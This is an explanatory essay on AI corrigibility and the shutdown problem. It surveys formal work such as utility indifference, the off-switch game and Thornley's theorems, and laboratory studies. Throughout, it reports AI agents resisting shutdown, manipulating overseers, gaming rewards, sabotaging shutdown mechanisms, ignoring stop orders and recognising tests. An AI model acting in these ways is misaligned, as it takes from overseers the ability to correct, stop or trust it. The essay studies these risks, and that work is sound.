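Just as a coffee-fetching machine has a reason to avoid shutdown, an agent has a reason to avoid changes to its goal. Suppose a company builds an agent to maximise sales, then decides that the agent should have aimed at satisfied customers. If the company changes the goal, the agent will make fewer sales, which is a bad result by its present goal. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent the change, even if it understands exactly what the company meant. It might do so by behaving as if it already cared about satisfied customers.

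Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked how to build agents that have no such incentive. They require four things of a corrigible agent:

- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It repairs safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault.
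- It stays correctable as it changes, and any new agents it creates are corrigible too.

Corrigibility therefore requires more than stopping on command. An agent that always stops when told to still fails the second requirement if it persuades its operators that they have no reason to stop it.

Soares and colleagues think it would be a mistake to penalise the agent for lying or for blocking the button, though this may seem an obvious solution. The agent would still benefit from misleading people and would have a reason to look for methods that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to fight the heating coil. A better design would remove the agent's incentive to mislead people or block the button.

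### Making an agent indifferent to its off switch

Soares and colleagues study corrigibility with a simple model in which the agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The researchers want the agent to shut down if someone presses the button, and not to prevent or cause the press. Any machines it builds should also obey the button. Otherwise, the agent should do its normal job as well as it can.

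It is hard to stop an agent from preventing a shutdown without giving it a reason to cause one. Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 100 points to it and its programmers are 50% likely to press the shutdown button. If shutting down earns 60 points, the agent expects 80 points if it doesn't interfere. It would get 90 by blocking the button, if doing so took 10 points' worth of effort. If shutting down earns 150 points, the agent does best by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. It has no reason to interfere only if shutting down earns exactly 100 points, and that figure changes whenever the expected value of its normal work does.

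Utility indifference, a technique that Stuart Armstrong devised, adjusts the figure automatically. If someone presses the button, the agent receives its normal payoff for shutting down plus a correction:

correction = (payoff it would expect if nobody pressed the button) − (payoff it would expect from shutting down)

The agent then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. If it wins a lottery and has much more to lose from shutdown, the correction rises by the same amount. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down on command and won't sacrifice any of its normal work to change the chance of a shutdown.

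However, the agent also won't sacrifice any of its normal work to stay fully correctable. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines obey the shutdown button would take slightly longer. The agent won't spend the extra time, however dangerous the machines would be after a shutdown, because the correction compensates it for that danger. *Human Control* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general model, in which utility indifference guarantees only a weak form of obedience and the agent may build other agents that don't obey.

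The second flaw is that the agent can gain by arranging for its shutdown button to be pressed after bad news, which Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the payoff "if nobody pressed the button" is 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 after tails as well. It therefore builds the arm, as if pressing the button could stop bad news from happening. In a more serious case, an agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive after any disappointment, so that people would press the button for it.

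Soares and colleagues suggest that calculating the correction differently might fix the second flaw, but they think the first is harder to fix. They also point out that "shut down" can be hard to define. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every crane at once could kill someone, but letting the agent make the site safe first could mean leaving it running for days.

### The off-switch game

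In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried to give the agent a positive reason to keep its off switch. In their game, a robot works for a human but doesn't know exactly what the human wants. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it continue or switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Its options have these expected values:

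- Acting immediately: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring to a human who never makes mistakes: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, for a robot overseen by a faultless human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its action could be either helpful or harmful. This is because the human will stop the action exactly when it is harmful, so an order to switch off is evidence to the robot that it was about to do harm. Being switched off by lightning would be no evidence of what the human wants.

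Real people make mistakes. Suppose the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.2 × (−20) × *e* = 8 − 12*e*

This falls below 4, the value of acting immediately, once *e* exceeds one third. Sometimes ignoring the human is plainly right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

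The robot tolerates less human error as it grows more confident that the action is good. In the table, only this confidence changes, and the payoffs stay at 10 and −20.

| Robot's confidence | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Human error rate above which acting wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

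A robot that is certain an action is good gains nothing by deferring to a human, even a faultless one, and loses something if the human might make a mistake. This is worrying because a more capable AI will probably have better grounds for confidence and also find more errors in human judgement, both of which weaken its reason to defer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, so the problem doesn't depend on these particular numbers.

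Designers could make the robot less sure of itself than the evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

The model also assumes that the human can judge the action and respond in time. Suppose the human never makes a mistake, but the opportunity disappears if they don't answer quickly enough. If they answer in time only 40% of the time, deferring is worth 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, less than the 4 from acting immediately. The timing condition for human control therefore also affects the AI's incentives, since an agent that cares about results has less reason to consult people who are too slow.

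### When the agent's picture of people is wrong

In the off-switch game, the robot already aims to do what is best for the human and is only unsure what that is. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that giving an AI this aim is itself a difficult open problem. Soares and colleagues give an example of how it could go wrong. Programmers tell an agent to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction and leave it uncertain about what satisfies people, and the agent starts drugging them. It might try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop the drugs, because it has no uncertainty about whether satisfaction is the right goal, which is where the programmers went wrong.

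*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) develops this criticism. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the more general framework behind the off-switch game, an AI learns what a person wants while helping them. If its initial assumptions about that person's values or rationality are wrong, the AI may ignore a shutdown order. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that nobody can work out both what people want and how rational they are just by watching them. Someone who keeps buying cigarettes might want to smoke or might be failing to quit. The programmers have to build in an assumption about which is more likely, and it could be wrong.

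Another gap, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn what the human wants in some other way, it might do better to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself whether to continue.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) found that an AI and a human with different information can disagree even if the AI has the right aim and the human is rational. For example, a warning light might make an engineer think that an AI's repair will damage a pump. The AI knows that the light is faulty but can't explain this in time. The engineer would be right to stop the repair given what she knows, so an AI that shares her aims has a reason not to ask her. This might be harmless for one pump. But when an AI knows far more than its supervisors, such cases could be common, and the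 supervisors couldn't easily tell them apart from cases in which the AI is wrong.

### Thornley's theorems

The off-switch game describes an agent that is trying to help. Thornley proves three theorems about a much wider range of agents, including ones whose goals turned out badly.

According to the first, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. This result requires six conditions, most of which seem hard to give up in a useful agent. For example, the agent must think at least one step ahead and prefer a higher chance of a better outcome.

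This theorem would not apply to an agent that had no preference about the button, but the second theorem shows that such indifference will be rare. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover between zero and five in either a short run or a long one. That gives 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. If the agent prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length, it can be indifferent about at most six of those pairs. For instance, if it considers three facts in a short run as good as two in a long one, it must prefer three facts in a long run to three in a short one. In at least 30 of the 36 pairs, it therefore prefers one run to the other, which gives it a reason to affect when it shuts down.

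According to the third theorem, an agent that will accept a small loss now for a larger gain later will, in some cases, also accept a loss now to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed later. The more patient the agent is, the larger the loss it will accept. This is a problem because people want agents that are patient enough to plan ahead.

### Agents that don't compare long and short lives

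The second and third theorems assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to violate this assumption by having preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. People's preferences can have similar gaps. You might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, even though you prefer mint with chocolate chips to plain mint.

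An example adapted from Thornley shows how this could prevent resistance. In it, an agent cares only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip today and has a 10% chance of still running tomorrow, when it would make two more. If it resists, it makes none today but has a 90% chance of still running tomorrow and making two.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
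| Paperclips if it stops after today | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if it runs through tomorrow | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent decides by the bottom row and resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares only runs of equal length. In both cases it makes one fewer paperclip if it resists, so it allows shutdown. This proposal is attractive because it works even though the agent's goal is wrong.

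The agent can still invest for the future. For example, it might be able to earn its user either $1 today, or nothing today and $3 tomorrow if it is still running. Thornley shows how to train it to choose the $3, as if it had no influence over when it would shut down. But if the designers give both possible shutdown times equal weight, it would choose the $3 even with a 99% chance of shutdown tonight, which makes the investment worth only 3 cents on average. The designers would have to set the weights carefully to avoid such wasteful choices.

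The agent might still get in the way of shutdown, for example by building its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient place. Thornley thinks people could deal with this by having several ways to shut it down. The agent might also build other agents that resist shutdown. Copies of itself would share its lack of preference, but a newly designed helper might not, and the proposal doesn't rule out the agent building one. Thornley expects people to notice such attempts, because the agent won't give up anything to hide them if the only benefit is a longer life.

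Early tests are encouraging. *towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* reports training two small language models to choose at random between short and long tasks while still picking the best option of each length. The models then faced a new kind of problem, in which they could delay shutdown by giving something up. Training cut the average probability of choosing to delay from 62% to 30% in one model and from 42% to 23% in the other. However, the models were answering multiple-choice questions, and a 23% chance of interfering with shutdown would be far too high in a powerful agent.

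### Is the problem as hard as the theorems suggest?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that these results support fears of an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would require an agent to resist shutdown even when continuing would cause a catastrophe and people had asked it to stop. Thorstad compares such a request to asking a dog to drop something disgusting. The dog would rather eat it, but it also prefers to drop it when asked. Thornley's first theorem describes what an agent does before anyone has asked it to stop. An urgent request could change the agent's decision, both because it is evidence of danger and because the agent may care about respecting people's wishes. An imperfectly aligned agent may still care about those wishes, much as Thorstad's dog sometimes disobeys but would not eat its owner.

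Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar for assuming that all ways of generalising from training are equally likely, an assumption Bengio's panel questioned too. On that assumption, an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes might well steal an albino snake, because it has never seen one. Current AI models generalise much better than this. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It argues that knowing what would happen if we rearranged an agent's values in most possible ways tells us little about how the agent will behave with the values it actually has.

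These criticisms seem right about what the theorems prove, but they don't show that agents will comply. Thorstad's agent stops because it takes the request as good evidence or cares about the people making it. The off-switch game shows that the evidence may not be enough if the agent is very confident or thinks people often make mistakes. Thornley's proposal is meant as a backup for cases in which developers have failed to make the agent care. Whether it is worth having depends on how likely those cases are, and the theorems don't give a probability.

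The backup also makes the agent less useful. Thorstad describes a grid in which an agent collects coins and can press a button to extend the game. An ordinary agent presses it whenever that leads to more coins. An agent trained in Thornley's way chooses at random between a short game and a long one, even if the long game offers a thousand times as many coins. This doesn't lower its score on the tests mentioned earlier, which compare its result only with the best possible one for the game length it chose. A company using such agents would probably notice the difference if its competitors used ordinary ones.

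*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward score can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements across a broad class of situations. In the proof, the agent receives no reward after shutdown, but it can tamper with its own reward to get more than any honest work would bring. One response is to rank objectives so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh a shutdown order. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for this, among other conditions. "Non-Archimedean" means that some things matter more than any quantity of others.

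*Corrigibility Transformation* describes a more general way to convert any goal into a version that accepts updates. The method meets four of the five requirements, and an extension covers the fifth, which concerns agents the AI creates. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to a long series of decisions. At each one, the AI either acts or asks a human, and its reason to ask comes from the rewards it has learned.

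Together these results make the original problem look less hopeless than it did in 2015. But they are proofs about simplified agents, and developers can't yet confirm that a large language model has the preferences a proof requires. In practice, developers write down the behaviour they want and try to train models to follow it.

### What developers ask of their models

Three companies have published such descriptions, and they differ in what they put first. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company describes faithfulness as the foundation in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026). Models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest sign of it, within firm limits set by OpenAI and subject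 to human oversight. This resembles the off-switch game, in which an order is very good evidence of what someone wants.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct is stricter. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), it ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and they must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. This resembles ranked objectives, since no task justifies evading control. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when the company published it in September 2026, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

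The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 separates refusing an order from resisting correction. Claude may object to a task or decline it as a conscientious objector, but it should not lie, sabotage work, escape to another computer, or resist retraining or shutdown. Anthropic generally puts this kind of safety above Claude's other ethical judgements because training is imperfect and a model could have bad values without knowing it.

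A model that treats every instruction as binding will carry out harmful orders, while one that acts on its own judgement whatever people say might prevent a good correction. Anthropic's rule avoids both problems by letting the model refuse to act. Inaction can be dangerous, for example when a model runs a hospital's power supply, but people can usually recover from a refusal more easily than from sabotage.

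All three documents describe what the companies want, but training may not produce it. Soares and colleagues' requirements cover more than shutdown. A model could obey every stop order and still leave people less able to judge when to give one, for example by writing reports that are accurate but too long for anyone to read.

### Who gives the orders?

Critics of corrigibility worry that AI systems that do whatever their controllers want would make a dictator's job easier, by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Humans would still control the AI systems, but most people could lose control over the outcomes that matter to them.

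Anthropic's constitution notes that people who seize power illegitimately have usually needed many others to cooperate. It asks Claude to refuse to help with such seizures, as those others might, even if the request comes from Anthropic. If someone steals the model, Claude should stop helping but still not resist shutdown or retraining.

This is a safeguard against ordinary users, who can't retrain the model. It is much weaker against whoever controls training, because a corrigible model accepts modification. A government that took over an AI company could train the refusals away, and this would be easier the more corrigible the model was. Designers could try to prevent this by making the model resist retraining for bad purposes, but then the model would have to decide which purposes are bad. If its values were wrong, it might resist retraining meant to correct them.

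A technical rule can't resolve this, because it has to specify whose corrections count. A company could require several people to approve any change to a model's values, or a law could require approval from an outside body. Either arrangement would keep the model correctable without giving one person complete control over it, but would also slow correction, which could be harmful in an emergency. One way to reduce that risk is to let many people stop a model but require wide agreement before anyone changes what it will do.

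### Would a corrigible AI for everyone be enough?

If developers solved the technical problem of corrigibility and everyone had a capable, corrigible AI of their own, no single group would have a monopoly on obedient AI. Researchers disagree about whether this would prevent gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as institutions stop needing people.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks corrigible AI would help people keep control. In online discussions of the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper, he agreed with a commenter who argued that a truly corrigible AI is an extension of its user, more like an artificial leg than a sedan chair. Such assistants would help people understand what was happening to them, and could manage their property and represent their interests. Greenblatt and others also expect that AI systems working for particular people would start working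 to prevent gradual disempowerment, since it threatens the people they serve.

Kulveit and colleagues disagree, saying that methods of aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in his essay *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. Kulveit and colleagues still see a use for personal AI, and one of their proposals is to develop AI delegates that can represent people faithfully and keep up with the competition.

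In the same online discussion, one of the paper's authors explained the disagreement by saying that even perfectly loyal representatives might fail to solve collective action problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off. For example, several neighbouring states in an arms race might each have a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a treaty, but they might also find cleverer ways to threaten each other, or a weaker state might reject a complicated deal for fear of losing its power later. The author was unsure which was more likely, and said the main question was whether such problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

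An invented example with two companies shows why loyalty alone doesn't settle this. Each can keep human managers or let AI run the business.

| Profits (first company, second company) | Second keeps managers | Second lets AI run it |
|---|---|---|
| **First keeps managers** | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| **First lets AI run it** | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

Each company earns 2 more by handing control to AI, whatever the other does. Even honest, obedient advisers would therefore recommend it to both companies, and each would end up with 6 instead of 10. The advisers could help only by changing the situation, for instance by negotiating a contract that both sides can check and enforce. AI might make this much easier, since it can read long contracts and monitor compliance cheaply. But with millions of companies in many countries, someone has to enforce the agreement against those that refuse to sign.

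Mowshowitz is more pessimistic than Kulveit and colleagues. He expects many owners to let their AI systems act on their own because supervision slows the systems down, and he expects owners who insist on supervising to lose to those who don't. If so, AI systems might remain corrigible, but no owner could make use of that and stay competitive. He also criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for assuming that people will control every AI because they own it.

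Loyal representation also helps people less when they have little to bargain with. The same *Gradual Disempowerment* author imagines monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some humans represent the monkeys faithfully, but others care only about growth. The monkeys' representatives can't earn as much as people who work for themselves, so they slowly lose influence. Eventually the monkeys have to sell the forest, and rent uses up the proceeds. Humans with AI representatives might be in a better position, because they start out owning almost everything and writing the laws. How long that advantage would last depends on whether they protect it before their work loses its value.

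Greenblatt's argument seems strongest where people mainly lack information or expertise. An assistant could help a worker find out earlier that their employer is quietly replacing staff and organise a response, or help a voter understand a complicated bill. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is stronger where people already understand the problem but would lose too much by acting alone. Greenblatt and Kulveit and colleagues also assume that everyone gets an equally good assistant. Otherwise, the inequality might persist because the people who lose from it don't notice, as in Anthropic's trading experiment.

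Treating a corrigible AI as an extension of its user is also problematic, because the AI can do exactly as its user says and still have a large influence on what the user decides to say. The professionals who worked with Claude Code in the coin-toss trial could overrule it at any time, but they usually adopted whichever method it favoured. To prevent this influence, designers would have to broaden corrigibility to include keeping people informed enough to disagree.

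### When does corrigibility protect control over outcomes?

Corrigibility isn't always necessary. People can control a weak system by force, as they control MuZero, and they can live with some systems that they can't take back, such as old computer viruses. An AI that resisted all correction could even produce a good future if its goals happened to be right and stayed that way. Relying on this would be a gamble, because nobody has a reliable way to check beforehand that the goals are right and will stay so.

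Corrigibility becomes necessary when an AI is powerful enough to defeat attempts to stop it and people may have made a mistake in its goals. Without corrigibility, they might be unable to fix even a mistake they had found and understood. Containment and backups can reduce the need for corrigibility, but they protect less as the AI becomes more capable and gets more access.

In a limited setting, corrigibility can be close to sufficient for keeping control. If a water company manages its reservoirs with a corrigible system, corrigibility ensures that the system cooperates. The company would keep control if its engineers could recognise a bad decision, its crews could close the gates in time, and it could supply water without the system. The company would also have to want the same result as the people who depend on it.

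Those other conditions are harder to meet across a whole society. Suppose every machine in the production web story had accepted shutdown from the beginning. The board members would still have had records they couldn't read, rivals who might not stop when they did, and a population that needed what the machines produced.

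## Laboratory experiments on AI models

Researchers can partly test whether AI systems accept shutdown by giving a model a task, ordering it to stop and observing what it does. It is harder to say what the behaviour means, or whether the model would do the same in real use.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of AI models and grades the strength of the evidence each can provide. It looks for eight properties that writers on active loss of control generally consider necessary for it, such as the ability to deceive people strategically. The review covers only AI systems that come to resist control without anyone intending it, so it leaves out passive loss of control.

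### How the grading works

The grades depend on three kinds of validity, which a driving test can illustrate. A written exam would lack construct validity, because it measures knowledge of the rules rather than the ability to drive. A test of parking alone would lack content validity, because it would leave out most of driving. A test on an empty airfield would lack external validity, because the result might not hold in traffic.

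Laboratory experiments on AI models can be misleading. A model that correctly answers questions about itself may have memorised the answers. A model that can copy its files to another computer may be unable to keep running there. A model that misbehaves in a fictional company might behave well in a real one.

Three of the researchers independently scored each study on each kind of validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority score was used. Some studies tested several properties, so the researchers scored 25 pairs of study and property. A single "insufficient" made a study's evidence speculative. Otherwise, two or more scores of "reasonable" made the property highly plausible, or highly implausible if the study counted against it, and fewer than two made it weakly plausible or weakly implausible. The researchers then combined the studies of each property,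 and called the result speculative if the evidence was about evenly divided.

| Property | Meaning | Studies for | Studies against | Speculative studies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting towards goals without help | 2 | 0 | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 | 1 | 0 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing an unintended goal that worked well in training | 1 | 0 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
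| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | 0 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Scoring well in a way designers did not intend | 2 | 0 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | 0 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | 2 | 3 | 1 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to achieve something | 4 | 1 | 2 | Weakly plausible |

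The label "weakly plausible" covers quite different amounts of evidence. The evidence for strategic deception comes from seven studies, though most of them prompted the models heavily. The evidence for goal misgeneralisation comes from one study, and Uuk and colleagues doubt that it measured the right thing. One study found that models could replicate autonomously, and another found that they lacked some of the necessary skills. Neither tested whether a copy could survive for long against realistic obstacles.

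The verdicts also depend on how strict the graders are. All three graders agreed on 45 of the 75 scores, and two of the three agreed on 29 more. But 79% of all individual ratings were "proceed with caution", so the graders would often have agreed by chance. Uuk and colleagues calculated that under stricter grading, strategic deception would be the only property still rated weakly plausible. Under more generous grading, strategic deception and agency would become highly plausible, and situational awareness would go from implausible to plausible.

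### Why "weakly plausible" isn't a probability

"Weakly plausible" means that some evidence points towards a property, but that evidence has serious flaws. The property may still be real, just as a leg may be broken when the only sign of it is a blurred X-ray. The grade depends on the evidence, so a better experiment could raise it even if the models stayed the same, and a more dangerous new model wouldn't change it if nobody tested that model.

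Uuk and colleagues judge loss of control itself to be "weakly plausible", but they don't calculate this from the eight verdicts. Nobody knows how the properties combine, or whether all of them together would be enough for people to lose control.

The choice of studies could also have biased the results, because the researchers favoured influential work, and striking demonstrations attract more attention than experiments that find nothing. They point out that this should have made the evidence look stronger, yet most verdicts were still weak. They also cite a comparison with 1970s research on ape language as a warning against reading humanlike strategy into behaviour that has a simpler explanation.

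### Models that recognise tests

The verdict on situational awareness would be the most reassuring of the eight if it still held, because a model that can't tell a test from real use can't behave well only during tests. The verdict relies heavily on a 2025 study in which models failed situational awareness tasks, the only study in the review with two scores of "reasonable". But the review covers systems only up to mid-2025, and models have improved since.

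Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. Given one of each, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The weakest models would do so about 76% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did best among their company's models.

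Some models may have recognised published test questions, which is why Uuk and colleagues rated a similar earlier study "insufficient". The objection is fair if the aim is to measure self-knowledge, but it matters much less for safety testing, because a model that recognises a test from memory can still change its behaviour.

It is less clear whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. In the robot-control tests of *SayDo* (2026), the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its written reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because an obviously dangerous task may both look more like a test and be easier to refuse. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments that inserted or removed such reasoning. In one, this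 changed how often models acted covertly, but in another it had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The problem already affects real assessments. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

### One shutdown experiment in detail

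The same three kinds of validity also apply to an experiment that isn't among the 19. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* recreated the situation to find out why. The researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to request maths problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. When it requested the third problem, a message warned that its next request would shut it down. To comply with the shutdown, it had to make that request and leave the task unfinished.

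The researchers ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times and changed what they told the model.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
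| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

In some of the remaining runs, the model tried to interfere with the shutdown mechanism. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

Google DeepMind concluded that the model was confused about which instruction mattered more, and that this experiment gives little evidence of a survival drive. The 7% figure overstates how often the model resisted, because the researchers counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, including an attempt to submit the answers early. Sometimes the model made no request because it thought this was how to accept a shutdown. The clearest instructions corrected that misunderstanding and also set priorities, so either or both changes could explain the rise from 84% to 100%.

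A commenter on the post objected that confusion isn't the best explanation. In the commenter's view, the model worked out that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, as instrumental convergence predicts, and a firm instruction then outweighed that reasoning. If so, developers can't write a firm instruction against every harmful shortcut a more capable model might find. The reply was that the source of the goal matters. People can limit a goal they supplied in the prompt by adding another sentence, but that might not work on a goal the model acquired in training. The experiment can't settle the disagreement because both explanations predict the same results.

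The experiment also has limited content validity because it tested only one kind of shutdown, during a short maths task, and none of Soares and colleagues' other requirements for corrigibility.

External validity is probably the weakest point. Of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply without an advance warning, a third included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Failures were fewer after a warning, but 89% of them included this speculation. Palisade still found some resistance with its own clearer instructions, so the perfect scores may depend on the exact wording. Even if the wording did not matter, zero failures in 1,000 runs would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million shutdowns.

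The conclusion about self-preservation is based on two studies with similar weaknesses. In one, which tested 16 models, the model could protect its goal only by doing something harmful. In the other, models resisted changes to their values much less when the researchers removed explicit information about the planned change.

### Stop orders for newer models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models in more varied situations. The researchers cut off recordings of AI agents doing programming work partway through, inserted an order to stop and recorded what the model did next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or check a digital signature that showed whether the order was genuine. The plan called for 63,000 tests, giving each model six differently worded orders at ten points in each of 150 recordings.

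Most models usually stopped. The models postponed, refused or carried on working in 0.8% of responses on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate on any single set, 11.7%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

Some models carried on even after confirming that the order was genuine, often to finish the job. Confusion explains part of this result too. In nearly a fifth of the non-compliant responses that the researchers could classify from the developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop but used the command for postponing. When an order said that the budget was nearly used up, the model Kimi K3 took it as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

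Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller version in which the models couldn't check signatures. They report that this made non-compliance much more common, but they counted it differently in the two versions. A response that neither stopped nor did any work counted as non-compliance only when signatures were unavailable. To avoid this problem, the table below gives the share of responses that didn't register a stop, for whatever reason, on the set of tasks where models did worst. The last column comes from another test without signatures, in which the researchers planted fake stop orders in the data the agents were reading.

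| Model | Didn't stop, signature available | Didn't stop, no signature | Obeyed a fake order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Signatures still helped six of the seven models, though some by less than the published comparison suggests. DeepSeek did much worse with signatures, perhaps because the reply format was more complicated.

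A high rate of stopping isn't always good, because accepting correction is useful only if a model can tell who is entitled to give it. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always obeyed genuine orders, but it also obeyed most of the fake ones, so a stranger could have interrupted its work. Qwen ignored every fake order, but also nearly half of the genuine ones. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests which of 12 models accept correction without being easy to exploit.

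*ShutdownMod* clearly improves external validity. Two AI judges rated the tests built from developers' sessions about as test-like as genuine conversations from another collection, and much less test-like than the other two sets. But all the tasks involved programming, and the software blocked any commands the models issued. Biyani and colleagues also point out that an agent would get a perfect score if it persuaded its operator never to request a shutdown.

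### The limits of realistic testing

Uuk and colleagues did not grade any study's external validity as "reasonable". Researchers can fix some of the causes of low validity by testing more models and using more natural tasks, as *ShutdownMod* does. For the most dangerous properties, Uuk and colleagues think high external validity may be impossible to reach responsibly. To find out whether a system could spread beyond its developer's control, researchers would have to give it real networks and resources, and they might not be able to regain control of it if it succeeded.

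If this is right, some properties may never be graded above "weakly plausible" on laboratory evidence, even if models have them. Regulators who wait for a "highly plausible" grade might not act until after an accident. But the same limit makes it hard to show that a model lacks a dangerous property, so a weak grade isn't evidence of hidden danger either. Uuk and colleagues recommend more realistic tests, independent evaluators and monitoring of systems in use, but warn that people may be unable to detect or reverse the worst incidents. Real incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, can provide evidence that would be irresponsible to produce on purpose.

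### What a test of one model can show

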